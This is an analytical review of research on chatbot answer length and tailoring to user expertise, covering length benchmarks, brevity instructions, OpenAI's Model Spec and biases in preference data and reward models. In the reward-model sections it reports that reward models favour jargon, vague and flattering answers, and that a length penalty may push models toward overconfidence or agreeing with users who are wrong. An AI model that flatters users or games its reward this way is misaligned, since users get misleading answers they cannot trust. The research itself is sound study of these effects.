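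Neither study shows whether novices would have preferred a good, simple explanation. In the June sample, only one conversation in twenty was labeled beginner or intermediate, and those labels don't mean that Copilot had explained something well in plain language.

### More words from the user

Palta and colleagues measured engagement by the number of words the user wrote. Users with more expertise wrote more, and users at each level tended to write more when Copilot's level was close to their own. Novices and beginners wrote more to a novice or beginner assistant, although satisfaction scores were higher with an expert one. Palta and colleagues suggest an assistant that is generally expert but close enough to the user's level to keep them engaged.

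Poor answers could explain the novices' engagement at least as well. If a novice-level answer is vague or mistaken, the user has to rephrase the question or explain what went wrong, and both count as engagement. An assistant that gave each novice the right answer the first time would score badly on this measure.

Some people may be classified as experts partly because they write more, which gives the classifier more evidence of what they know. A programmer who pastes in an error report and describes three failed fixes will look more expert than one who types "code not working", even if they know the same amount. SPUR already distinguishes repeated requests from curious follow-up questions, so researchers could count the words in each separately, which would be more useful than counting the total.

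### Changing the level on purpose

Palta and colleagues acknowledge that their results are correlations and call for experiments that vary the assistant's level. The follow-up to the typing study by Park and colleagues is close to such an experiment. In it, 16 people preferred tailored answers to ordinary ones from the same model, which is better evidence that fitting an answer to the user can raise satisfaction.

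Tailoring can also fail to match answers to the listener's level. *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025) compared a personalized assistant with an ordinary one while people took a timed test. Participants rated the personalized assistant higher for helpfulness (3.08 against 2.84) but lower for ease of understanding (3.46 against 3.61). Experts thought it matched their level better, while non-experts thought the ordinary one did. The researchers suspect that the personalized assistant's answers were too wordy and still contained advanced terms, even though it was supposed to reduce jargon for non-experts.

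### Newer logs

The Copilot conversations are about two and a half years old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current assistants. More recently, *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) analysed a million conversations with Claude from November 2025. Claude itself estimated how many years of education someone would need to understand the user's messages, and how many to understand the replies.

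Users' prompts and Claude's answers both averaged 12.2 years. For software development both averaged 13.8, and for everyday personal tasks the prompts averaged 9.1 and the answers 9.4. The correlation between the two was 0.925 across 117 countries and 0.928 across US states. Appel and colleagues conclude that Claude tends to give sophisticated answers only when users write sophisticated prompts.

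This looks like a much closer match than Copilot's, but the two studies aren't comparable. Years of education describe how hard a text is to read, while Palta and colleagues tried to judge expertise in a subject. Averages also hide mismatches, because a reply four years too advanced and another four years too simple cancel out. Countries where people ask more about software would have higher figures for both prompts and replies even if Claude adjusted only to the topic. The study also didn't measure user satisfaction. Anthropic (2026) has since extended the series to conversations from February 2026, which still predate the current models.

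## Measurements of surplus length, and the settings meant to control it

Nobody had worked out how short the answers in the Copilot logs could have been, so the logs can't show how much of each answer was unnecessary. Length benchmarks provide that minimum length.

### YapBench

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, introduce YapBench, a set of 304 English prompts that need only a short reply:

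- 60 inputs with almost no content, such as "help" or a row of smileys, where the best reply is a brief request for clarification or an acknowledgement
- 126 factual questions with one short answer
- 118 requests for a single line of code, such as a command that counts the lines in a file

For each prompt, the researchers wrote a baseline, the shortest reply that would still be "correct, clear, and sufficient for a typical user". A model's score on a prompt is:

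surplus = max(0, length of reply − length of baseline)

Both lengths are in characters and leave out formatting marks. For "What is the largest planet in our solar system?" the baseline is "Jupiter", which has 7 characters. GPT-3.5-turbo replied with that one word and scored 0. "The largest planet in our solar system is Jupiter." has 50 characters, so a model that stopped there would score 43. DeepSeek-V3.2 went on to describe the planet's diameter, mass, composition and giant storm, then repeated that it was the largest. That reply has roughly 600 characters, nearly all of them surplus. (A model that answered "Venus" would also score 0, because 5 − 7 is negative.)

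Borisov and colleagues calculate a model's overall index by averaging its median surpluses from the three groups. They tested 76 models. These are some of the ten with the lowest scores.

| Model | Index | Almost no content | Factual questions | One line of code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 22.7 | 18 | 36 | 14 |
| GPT-4 | 51.2 | 44 | 28 | 81.5 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 70.2 | 55.5 | 153.5 | 1.5 |
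| GPT-4.1 mini | 75.7 | 30 | 42 | 155 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.8 | 190 | 49.5 | 21 |

GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, came first and GPT-5.2 ninth. Of the 64 points between them, 57 come from the inputs with almost no content, so the ranking doesn't show that newer models ramble in general. On factual questions, the median surplus was 49.5 characters for GPT-5.2 and 36 for GPT-3.5-turbo; for comparison, a plain sentence about Jupiter scores 43. GPT-5.2's usual fault was to write a couple of hundred characters in reply to "help" when it could have asked what was wrong.

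The index also hides large differences between models with similar totals. Grok 4 Fast was almost perfect on code but wordy about facts, while GPT-4.1 mini was wordy on code but almost perfect on facts. Because the index uses medians, a model could write a page in reply to a third of the prompts without affecting its score.

The correlation between release date and index was 0.21 for the 57 models with known dates. Borisov and colleagues take this as a sign that unwanted text tends to increase over time. That conclusion seems too strong, since release date accounts for only about 4% of the variation, and a correlation this large would occur about one time in nine if there were no trend. The models in the paper date from 2025 or earlier, though the researchers add newer ones to an online leaderboard. They tested every model without system instructions, so the models may behave differently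 in a product whose developer has asked for short answers.

YapBench doesn't check whether replies are correct. The researchers argue that almost any assistant can answer its prompts, which is fair for questions about capital cities but less so for some of the code, because a one-line pattern for matching text can still match the wrong things.

The benchmark's reliance on a "typical user" is the more important limitation for tailoring. When reviewers kept disagreeing about the shortest sufficient answer to a prompt, Borisov and colleagues rewrote the prompt or removed it. That makes the scores more reliable, but reviewers are most likely to disagree when the answer depends on who is asking, as with "Why does 0.1 + 0.2 come out wrong?" The benchmark therefore leaves out the prompts on which tailoring matters most. A model that gave every user the baseline answer would get a perfect score.

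### What the extra text contains

Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, looked at what the surplus consists of. Their main concern was energy use, which rises with the amount of text a model generates. They compared 12 models' answers to mostly factual questions with reference answers, then assigned each passage in 500 of the models' answers to one of six categories by hand. The last share in the table is what remains after subtracting the other five.

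| Type of text | Example | Share of text |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal answer | "Paris", when asked for the capital of France | 42% |
| Additional helpful information | Paris is a centre of art and culture | 21% |
| Irrelevant material | A remark about American recipes, when asked who discovered America | 18% |
| Reasoning or explanation | The steps for adding 2 and 2 | 11.5% |
| Conversational phrases | "I hope that helps!" | 5% |
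| Repetition | A summary of what the answer has just said | About 2% |

Irrelevant material, conversational phrases and repetition make up about a quarter of the text, and most of that is useless to anyone looking for information. Additional information and explanation make up about a third, and their value depends on the reader. A child doing homework may want the steps for a sum that an accountant would skip. Even the minimal answer is defined only by the question, and "repetition" covers only what the same answer has already said, not what the reader already knew.

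Much of the irrelevant text came from models that are now very old. On questions about tweets, Phi-3-mini's answers averaged 1,672 tokens, while the reference answers averaged 4. The share of irrelevant text is probably much lower in current assistants. Poddar and colleagues also noticed that the newer models in their sample, such as GPT-4o mini, added more information and explanation than older ones such as GPT-3.5. If that continued, a growing part of the surplus would be text that some readers want and others don't, and removing it for everyone would make answers worse for the readers who want it.

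*When LLMs Over-Answer* (2026) found a similar pattern in questions about languages that engineers use to describe computer hardware. It classes 65.7% of the models' answers as redundant and 69.1% as wordy, compared with 4.4% and 5.8% of accepted answers. The models typically gave the correct answer but added alternative solutions and background. Redundancy was worst for writing or debugging code and milder for conceptual questions.

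Alternative solutions are a kind of surplus that can be hardest on the people who know the least. An engineer can quickly choose among three versions of a circuit, but a beginner has to work out how they differ before using any of them, and may not be able to.

### When models pad because they are unsure

Some surplus text seems unrelated to the listener. In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) asked 14 models questions whose correct answers were at most three words long, and told them to reply as concisely as possible, with a single phrase if they could. They counted any reply of more than three tokens as verbose. On average, Llama 3 70B gave verbose replies 14% of the time and Mistral 7B 74%. They report 50% for GPT-4.

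The long replies were also worse, scoring 27.6 percentage points lower than the short ones on questions about research papers. The scoring should have favoured long replies, because it measured how much of the correct answer a reply contained.

The examples suggest why. One model described a dataset as very large when asked for its size, which was 3,029. Another answered "Pig, donkey, rabbit" when asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, and the correct answer was bunny costumes. A person who has forgotten an answer might also stay vague or name several possibilities in the hope that one is right.

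To test this explanation, the researchers estimated each model's uncertainty. Where they could see a model's internal probabilities, they measured how low a probability it assigned to its own wording. For the other models, they compared several answers to the same question. Uncertainty was higher for verbose replies on all five sets of questions. This doesn't prove that uncertainty causes the padding, because a difficult question could produce both. A better test would compare replies to the same question before and after giving the model the missing fact.

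In the rational speech act model, a speaker adds words when they help the listener. Here, the extra words seem to depend on what the speaker doesn't know. Experts could then perversely get more padding than novices, because they probably ask harder questions. The extra words are also a problem for novices, because only someone who already knows the story can pick "rabbit" out of the list of animals.

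One remedy in the study needs no information about the user. Whenever a weak model's reply is verbose, the system discards it and sends the question to a stronger model. On the questions about research papers, this cut the rate of verbose replies from 64% with Mistral alone to 16%.

### Does asking for brevity make answers better?

Telling models to be brief may not make them more accurate in general, even if padding often accompanies mistakes. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports that it raised large models' accuracy by 26 percentage points, but that figure applies to a small and unusual set of questions.

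Hakim ran 31 models on 1,485 questions from five standard tests of mathematics, science, reading and common sense. Small models did better than large ones on 115 of the questions. Hakim then gave those 115 questions to four large models and three small ones, with and without an instruction to be brief. The instruction set a word limit, such as 50 words for mathematics and 10 for reading comprehension. With it, the large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%, while the small models' accuracy fell from 84.4% to 81.3%.

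Choosing the questions this way exaggerates the benefit. Some of the large models' failures will have been flukes of the original wording, so almost any rewording should raise their scores on these questions and slightly lower the small models' scores, which is what happened. Hakim accepts that the measured narrowing of the gap between large and small models is an upper bound, partly because the four large models had done especially badly on these questions. A fairer test would apply the same instruction to the other 1,370 questions, where it might do harm. If it made no difference there, a gain of 26.3 points on 115 questions would be a gain of about 2 points over the whole set.

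The effect also depended on the kind of question. With brief answers, the large models overtook the small ones in mathematics and on harder science questions. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about passages, the gap in favour of the small models widened slightly, from 23.5 points to 24.3. Hakim's explanation is that readers of a passage have to combine several sentences, so working through them helps. Large and small models both became less accurate when told to give only the answer, without reasoning.

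Other evidence suggests that asking models to be brief can make their answers less complete. *BenchOverflow* (2026), a study of prompts that make models write at great length, also tested a brevity instruction. For several models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, the instruction turned some fully correct answers into partly correct ones, which still answered the question but left out supporting detail. That omission would matter little to a reader who already knew the detail, but the scores don't account for what the reader knows.

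Poddar and colleagues report that asking for only the minimal answer cut length by up to 88% and improved quality. But they measured quality by how closely the wording matched a short reference answer, using a measure that penalizes extra words, so shorter answers were likely to score better even if they were no more useful. The smoking audit's test of the factual-floor prompt was more informative, because the researchers counted the facts that remained when the prompt shortened several models' answers.

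### When the listener needs almost nothing

In counselling, it is sometimes right to say almost nothing. A client describing something painful may only need an "uh-huh" or "that sounds difficult" to keep going. These replies add no facts, but they suit a client who, at that moment, wants to talk.

Qi (2026), in *When Less Is More*, looked for such replies in seven collections of counselling conversations. They made up 4% to 21% of counsellors' turns in the three collections that came from people. In the four that language models wrote, Qi found 74 such replies in about 911,000 turns.

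Qi then asked models to write the next turn at moments where a human counsellor had given a minimal reply. These are the results for GPT-5.4 on 284 moments from Chinese conversations. Two other language models judged the replies. The quality score, out of 2.25, averages their ratings for comprehensiveness, professionalism, authenticity and safety. The interruption score runs from 0 to 5, and lower is better.

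| Who replied | Minimal replies | Average characters | Quality | Risk of interrupting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, ordinary prompt | 0% | 132 | 2.23 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.4, told to favour minimal replies | 97% | 9 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| Human counsellors | 100% | 5 | 0.46 | 0.12 |

Without the instruction, GPT-5.4 never gave a minimal reply, in Chinese or in Japanese. The judges rated its long replies almost perfect and the counsellors' replies very poor, though they also thought the long ones much more likely to interrupt the client. A developer who chose a model by its quality score would choose the one that interrupted people. (The same score would be a bad guide for training one.)

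The 97% shows that GPT-5.4 could be brief, but not that it could tell when to be. The instruction asked for a minimal reply while the client was still expressing something, and the test included only moments when a counsellor had replied minimally. A model that answered "mm" to everything would have got full marks for minimal replies. Counsellors gave such replies in only about 4% of their turns across the Chinese conversations, so that model would have been wrong most of the time in practice. A better test would also include moments when the client had finished and was waiting for help.

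### What OpenAI asks of its models

OpenAI publishes a Model Spec describing how it wants its models to behave. Interconnects' *OpenAI's Model (behavior) Spec, RLHF transparency, personalization questions* lists the defaults in the 2024 version, including "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". Thoroughness and efficiency conflict, like Horn's two principles, and the line itself includes no rule for weighing one against the other.

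On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), the new version "retires most detailed style guidance" and adds guidance on context, memory and personalization. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes a new subsection, "consider context carefully", on how conversations and memories should shape the model's understanding of what people intend and prefer. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company made the wider change because models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

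This is a sensible direction for getting answers to the right size, since a rule about style can't account for what a particular person knows. But a user's intentions and preferences are different from their knowledge. Someone can intend to fix a program, prefer short answers, and still need to hear about binary storage. Deciding how much to tell a stranger is often hard. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, thinks the new version is similar to the old one in practice, and complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach the model what to do in hard cases.

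*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's own test of whether models follow the Spec. The test, which predates the Spec's October version, has 596 short conversations, and another model grades each reply. GPT-4o complied in 72% of cases and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%. These totals cover everything from honesty to tone, so they don't show how often a model said too much or too little.

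In one of the test's examples, a developer's limit on length conflicts with a user's request. The developer has told the model to reply with a single haiku, no matter what, and a user writing a love poem asks for three to choose from. Under the Spec, the correct reply is one haiku. That is reasonable, because the developer may have good reasons for the limit and the user can ask again. But the developer set the limit before knowing who the users would be or what they would need.

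### Turning the length down for everyone

OpenAI has also shortened its models' answers directly. Releasebot lists a May 2026 update to GPT-5.5 Instant meant to produce fewer overly long replies and fewer bullet points. On the same day as the new Spec, OpenAI made GPT-6's replies in ChatGPT more concise for signed-out users and those on the free and low-priced Go plans. It did not change the main GPT-6 model for Plus and Pro subscribers. In November, the company said GPT-6.2 did better on demanding tasks with fewer output tokens, though the drop in tokens may reflect shorter hidden reasoning as well as shorter answers.

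Whether people subscribe is a poor guide to how much they know. In October, a retired engineer on the free plan and a 14-year-old who hadn't signed in both got the shorter replies, while a beginner who paid for Plus did not. The change may still have been good on average, if most replies were too long for most people.

Developers who build on OpenAI's models can also choose low, medium or high verbosity, an option that arrived with GPT-5 in 2025. In the earlier worked example of the expert and the novice, such a setting acts like a change in the extra cost of the long answer, which was originally 0.8. With everything else the same, it gives these results:

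| Extra cost of the long answer | Expert gets the long answer | Novice gets the long answer |
|---|---|---|
| −0.8 (a taste for length) | 85% | over 99% |
| 0 | 53% | 99% |
| 0.8 | 18% | 94% |
| 1.6 | 4% | 77% |
| 2.4 | 1% | 40% |

Raising the length penalty from −0.8 to 0.8 helps experts a great deal and harms novices very little, so a developer whose model is too wordy should shorten its answers. Raising it further does more harm to novices. At 2.4, experts almost never get the long answer, but 60% of novices get an answer they have a 10% chance of understanding.

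Each step down the table divides both readers' odds of getting the long answer by about 5, so the novice's odds are about 73 times the expert's at every setting. That ratio depends only on the speaker's estimates of what each reader would understand. If the speaker can't tell the two readers apart, the ratio is 1, and both have the same chance of getting the long answer at any given setting.

A developer could choose a different setting for each user, such as low verbosity for engineers and high for trainees. That would help, but the developer would first need to know which users were engineers, and engineers are novices in most subjects. The setting would also control only the length. The beginner's and the specialist's answers about 0.1 + 0.2 each have 52 words, so a word limit can't be used to choose between them. With verbosity on low, a specialist mistaken for a beginner would get a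 shorter explanation of binary storage.

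## Studies of preference data and reward models: where the pull towards length comes from

Developers need length settings partly because training tends to make answers longer. The raters who compare answers may favour longer ones, the reward model that learns from those comparisons may exaggerate the preference, and reinforcement learning then moves the assistant towards answers that score well. Researchers have measured all these steps, but mostly without recording what the raters already knew.

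### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

The usual reward model follows the Bradley–Terry formula introduced earlier. Rearranged, the formula gives the gap between the scores a and b of two answers, A and B:

a − b = ln(share who prefer A ÷ share who prefer B)

An even split gives a gap of 0, and a 60–40 split gives 0.41. The formula has no term for length, but the reward model has to predict the raters' choices from the text, and length is an easy clue to use.

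Raters' own preference for length seems modest. In *PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of answers in many languages, both people and language-model judges slightly favoured the longer of two answers, and people did so a little more. The judges chose the longer answer about 60% of the time when it was 40 to 100 words longer, and the preference weakened at larger differences.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a small preference for longer answers could have a large effect. They trained reward models on three sets of comparisons, then used each one to train a small Llama model. WebGPT contains people's choices between answers to open questions, Stack uses upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD contains conversations in which a model wrote both the good and the bad replies. The win rates measure how often simulated raters preferred the trained model's answers to those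 of the same model before reinforcement learning.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer answer preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens before and after training | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate with the learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
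| Win rate with a reward for length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

WebGPT's raters chose the longer answer only slightly more often than the shorter one, yet the reward model's scores followed length closely. To find out how much of the later gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues grouped answers of similar length and compared the rewards within each group before and after training. On WebGPT, rewards within the groups barely rose, so almost all of the gain came from writing longer answers.

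The reward model had low confidence on most of its training comparisons. Where its confidence was high, it mostly gave the longer answer the higher score, including when the raters had preferred the shorter one. It seems to have learned a lot from a small number of easy cases in which the longer answer happened to be the one raters preferred.

The bottom row of the table, the best-known result, is easy to misread because extra words alone don't explain it. The length-only reward had a target of 156 tokens for WebGPT, but the resulting answers averaged only 118. When Singhal and colleagues instead took the longest of eight answers from the original model, the average was 141 tokens and the win rate fell to 48%. Training on length must therefore have improved the answers in some other way too. The learned reward produced answers almost twice as long as the length-only reward did, and its win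 rate was two percentage points higher.

These were small models from 2023, but the last step still works the same way. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard reinforcement learning doubled the average length of Qwen3-8B's answers on a chat benchmark, from 1,171 tokens to 2,343. With a rescaled reward, the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8 and the answers averaged 1,178 tokens. So training could improve the answers, at least as the benchmark measures them, without making them noticeably longer.

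### Longer answers often contain more

Raters may reasonably choose a longer answer because it tells them more. This matters for how researchers correct for length.

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares a model's answers to 805 requests with a fixed set of reference answers. Models could do well on it by being wordy. The length-controlled version, from 2024, was an early correction for this. It fits a statistical model of the judge's choices, with length as one of the influences, and then removes the length term. Borisov and colleagues note that this made the results harder to manipulate with wordy answers and brought them closer to the rankings on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on models' answers.

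Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, argue against treating length as the cause. They divide the quality of an answer into desirability (whether it is correct, consistent and so on) and "information mass", which usually grows with length. When they pasted GPT-4's answer three times in a row, which added no information, the win rate fell below 50%. Asking for detail raised the win rate, and asking for concision lowered it. A prompt that asked for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70%.

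This is good evidence that the judge didn't simply reward length. But text pasted three times is an obvious fault, and the judge might miss subtler padding. The detailed answers were also longer, so that comparison can't separate a preference for detail from a preference for length. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4 chose a long discussion of how to decide whether a tweet is offensive, while people chose a much shorter one.

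Hu and colleagues' measure of information also doesn't account for what the reader already knows. They use conditional entropy, roughly how hard the answer is to predict from the question, so a paragraph on binary storage contains as much information for the floating-point specialist as for the beginner. Even if raters reward information rather than length, they will reward what is new to them, and the assistant will learn to include it for people who already know it.

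*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) separates length from completeness more directly. In 50 pairs of answers, one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long, and a fair judge should have called a tie. In another 25 pairs, one answer was complete and the other had been cut short. The table gives each judge's preference for the expanded version, which is the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter one.

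| Judge | Preference for the expanded answer |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

All five judges chose the complete answer over the truncated one in 88% to 100% of pairs. GPT-4o and Claude could therefore detect a missing ending without favoring padding, whereas Llama and the two Gemini models also favored padding. Claude's preference for brevity is slight, since −0.12 is a difference of six pairs out of 50.

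An answer that stops in the middle is easy to spot, so the test doesn't show that these judges would notice a missing warning about alcohol in an otherwise complete list. The test also assumes that the expansion was worthless. Some of the extra sentences might have been the explanation a novice needed, and then a tie would have been the wrong verdict.

### Answers that only sound expert

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested length and four other features: list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each one to exaggerate that feature while changing nothing else. GPT-4o then rewrote the result to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewrites so that any side effects of rewriting would be in both. Three people judged each pair, and the majority view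 counted.

Four reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. They chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. They also chose the vague version in about 61% of pairs. List formatting was the exception, as both the reward models and people heavily favoured it.

The figure for jargon is below half, so these reward models didn't prefer technical language, but they didn't mark it down as people did either. They disagreed with the majority on more than half of the jargon pairs. Given the two percentages, choices unrelated to people's would have produced disagreement on about 49%, so the scores contained no useful information about these people's preferences on jargon.

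The problem may start in the reward models' training data. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons from that data, when only one of the two answers contained jargon, raters chose it 54.4% of the time. Technical terms often come with expert content, so raters who value the content will tend to choose answers with the terms. A reward model can then learn to reward the terms even when the content is missing.

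The paper gives the example of a plain sentence saying that exercise helps with blood pressure and weight. The rewritten version refers to "hemodynamic homeostasis" and the breakdown of fat cells, but adds hardly anything the reader can use. An assistant could similarly replace "a computer can only get close to one tenth" with "finite binary representations of one tenth are necessarily only approximations". The floating-point specialist would get an answer that sounds suitably specialized and still not learn about the tie. An assistant that had learned this habit could look as if it were adapting to experts when it was only changing its vocabulary. That last point is a guess, since Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't tell the models who was reading.

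People's dislike of jargon also depends on who they are. The judges for that feature were crowd workers in the US and Britain, and GPT-4o's instructions were to write for "a technically proficient audience". So the experiment asked general readers about text meant for somebody else. Specialists might have chosen the technical version more often, particularly where a precise term replaces a long description. (For vagueness, which they tested on questions about language technology, the researchers did the judging themselves.)

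To correct the reward models, Bharadwaj and colleagues added training examples in which the rejected answer had an exaggerated feature. After training on jargon examples, the models chose jargon about 26 percentage points less often, and their rate of agreement with people rose by 17 points. After training on length examples, they chose the longer answer 15 points less often, but agreement rose by only 3.4 points, well within the margin of error, so it is unclear whether they learned when a longer answer is better.

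### When corrections go too far

Some newer reward models have the opposite bias. For a set of school mathematics problems, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, collected a correct solution and a wrong one, averaging 171 and 184 words. They then had a model expand the correct solution to about 477 words. A good reward model should score the correct solution above the wrong one equally often whether the correct one is short or long. The table shows the percentage of problems on which each model scored the correct solution higher. The last column gives the result for the long version after the researchers applied a correction.

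| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Long correct solution wins | Long, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 | 46.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 | 75.9 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 | 81.4 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 | 75.5 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 | 69.8 |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions were equally long, but it scored the correct one higher 84% of the time when that one was longer. The other four models, whose developers had tried to remove length bias, did worse when the correct solution was long than when it was short. AllenAI's model scored the wrong solution higher 19% of the time when the correct one was short and 44% of the time when it was long. None of the four scored the wrong solution higher more than half the time.

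A small model wrote the long solutions, and it may have introduced mistakes or written badly, either of which would justify a lower score. Fein and colleagues then found the direction in each reward model's internal activity that separated long solutions from short ones, and removed it. This restored most of the lost accuracy in three of the four newer models and hardly affected the short solutions, which suggests that length was at least part of the problem.

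This bias would be worst for learners, because these reward models score a correct solution lower when it spells out the steps. A specialist can use a three-line solution, but someone learning the method needs those steps.

Bharadwaj and colleagues found in 2025 that reward models favoured length, while Fein and colleagues found in 2026 that they penalized it. Both studies included models from the Skywork series, but the versions differed, and the longer answers were to general questions in one study and to mathematics problems in the other. A reward model can score long answers too high on some questions and too low on others.

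Correcting a reward model for length can itself cause length biases among answers to the same prompt, which are the answers compared in an assistant's training. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) re-examined a published method that adjusts scores until they no longer depend on length across a whole set of prompts. Across all the prompts together, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. Within prompts, however, all four of the newer reward models now penalized length on general requests, three of them more strongly than the original models had depended on it. On mathematics problems, all five models rewarded length.

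Lamparth and colleagues also trained a small Llama model with a penalty for each token. They tested three penalty strengths, one of which was zero, and repeated each run four times. These are the results with no penalty and with the strongest penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Stated confidence (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
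| Correct answers to open factual questions | 56% | 41% |

Under the penalty, the model wrote 17% less, became more confident and got far more questions wrong, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. A developer who checked only those questions would have thought the penalty had worked. The runs without a penalty kept the original model's accuracy and confidence, so the penalty caused the change, not reinforcement learning in general.

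Their explanation is that removing one way to earn reward makes the model rely more on others. Expressions of doubt make an answer longer, and reward models already score them lower. In the study by Fein and colleagues, a correct answer beat a wrong one about 23 percentage points less often if it began with an expression of uncertainty. A length penalty further reduces the reward for including one. The penalty may also have cut reasoning that such a small model needed to get the answer right, which would explain the lower accuracy more directly.

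A length penalty could also push a model towards flattery, because agreeing with someone takes fewer words than explaining why they are mistaken. In 14,375 answers from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, the answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others. But the length penalty didn't make the small Llama model measurably more likely to give in to users, so this remains only a possibility.

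Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting such biases and found that none reported enough to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it elsewhere. They also prove that no score based on a fixed set of answers can show this, because the same corrected reward can have different effects on different starting models. A developer has to train the assistant and then check its new answers for more than length. (The two papers share their lead researchers, so they aren't independent of each other.)

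### Seventy novices and thirty experts

All of these corrections are meant to find one right length. But suppose that 100 raters compare a long and a short answer to a question whose wording doesn't reveal who is asking. Seventy are novices who prefer the long answer, and thirty are experts who prefer the short one. As with the two floating-point answers at the start, this split gives the more popular answer a lead of ln(70 ÷ 30), or about 0.85, whoever is asking.

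Each rater in this example chose the answer that suited them, so none of them has a bias towards length. But in the rational speech act model, the lead works like a negative cost for length.

Reinforcement learning then turns the majority's preference into something close to a rule. Training usually balances the reward against a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and the size of that penalty is called β. The best result the training can reach is:

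new odds of the long answer = old odds × e^(lead ÷ β)

If the assistant starts at even odds and β is 1, it ends up giving the long answer 70% of the time, which matches the raters. If β is 0.1, it gives the long answer 99.98% of the time. Singhal and colleagues used 0.04 and Lamparth and colleagues used 0.02, though reward scales differ and training normally stops before it reaches this limit.

A length penalty doesn't solve the experts' problem. With a low β, a penalty of less than 0.85 on the long answer barely matters, because the long answer still scores higher, and a penalty of more than 0.85 gives everyone the short one. In the earlier worked example, novices understood the short answer 10% of the time and the long one 90% of the time, while experts understood them 90% and 95% of the time. About 92 of the 100 people would therefore understand the long answer, but only 34 would understand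 the short one. The larger penalty would save the 30 experts some reading, but 56 fewer novices would understand the answer.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, studied the general problem of hidden context, their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model isn't given. In their example, a company trains a chatbot to advise students on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for students from low-income families. The chatbot learns to leave it out, which saves most users a little time but deprives the poorer ones of information they depend on.

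With unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen answers, a Bradley–Terry reward model provably ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average chance of beating another. Borda count reflects how many people prefer an answer, but not how strongly.

That can work against a compromise. Suppose a third answer is short but explains its terms, and each group values the three answers as follows, on an invented scale from 0 to 10.

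| Answer | Value to a novice | Value to an expert | Average value to the 100 raters | Average chance of beating another answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 10 | 0 | 7 | 70% |
| Short, with terms explained | 9 | 9 | 9 | 50% |
| Short | 0 | 10 | 3 | 30% |

The compromise answer is nearly ideal for everyone and has the highest average value, but the long answer gets the highest reward. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that comparisons alone can't always reveal which answer has the highest average value, because a comparison records "slightly better" and "much better" the same way.

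Novices can also be the ones who lose. In the earlier worked example, the short answer was better on average only if more than 65% of readers were experts, because a novice loses nearly twice as much from the wrong answer as an expert does. But if raters vote for whichever answer suits them, the short answer wins whenever more than 50% are experts. With 60% experts, it would win the vote even though the long answer would do more good on average. The same problem arises in the Pell Grant case, where the groups differ in income rather than knowledge.

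### What the raters' expertise does to their choices

The arithmetic in this example is exact, but the two groups are invented. Researchers have measured a slight preference for length among raters, a stronger one in some reward models, and longer answers after training. None of the reward-model studies described here recorded what each rater knew about each question, so the claim that pooling novices and experts helps to produce long answers is an inference from the mathematics.

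When judging helpfulness in *Style Over Substance* (2023), expert raters favoured longer answers more strongly than crowd workers did, which is some evidence against the assumption that experts prefer short answers. The crowd workers rated short answers with several major factual errors almost as highly as short correct ones. If experts generally favour longer answers more than crowd workers do, adding more experts would increase the pull towards length.

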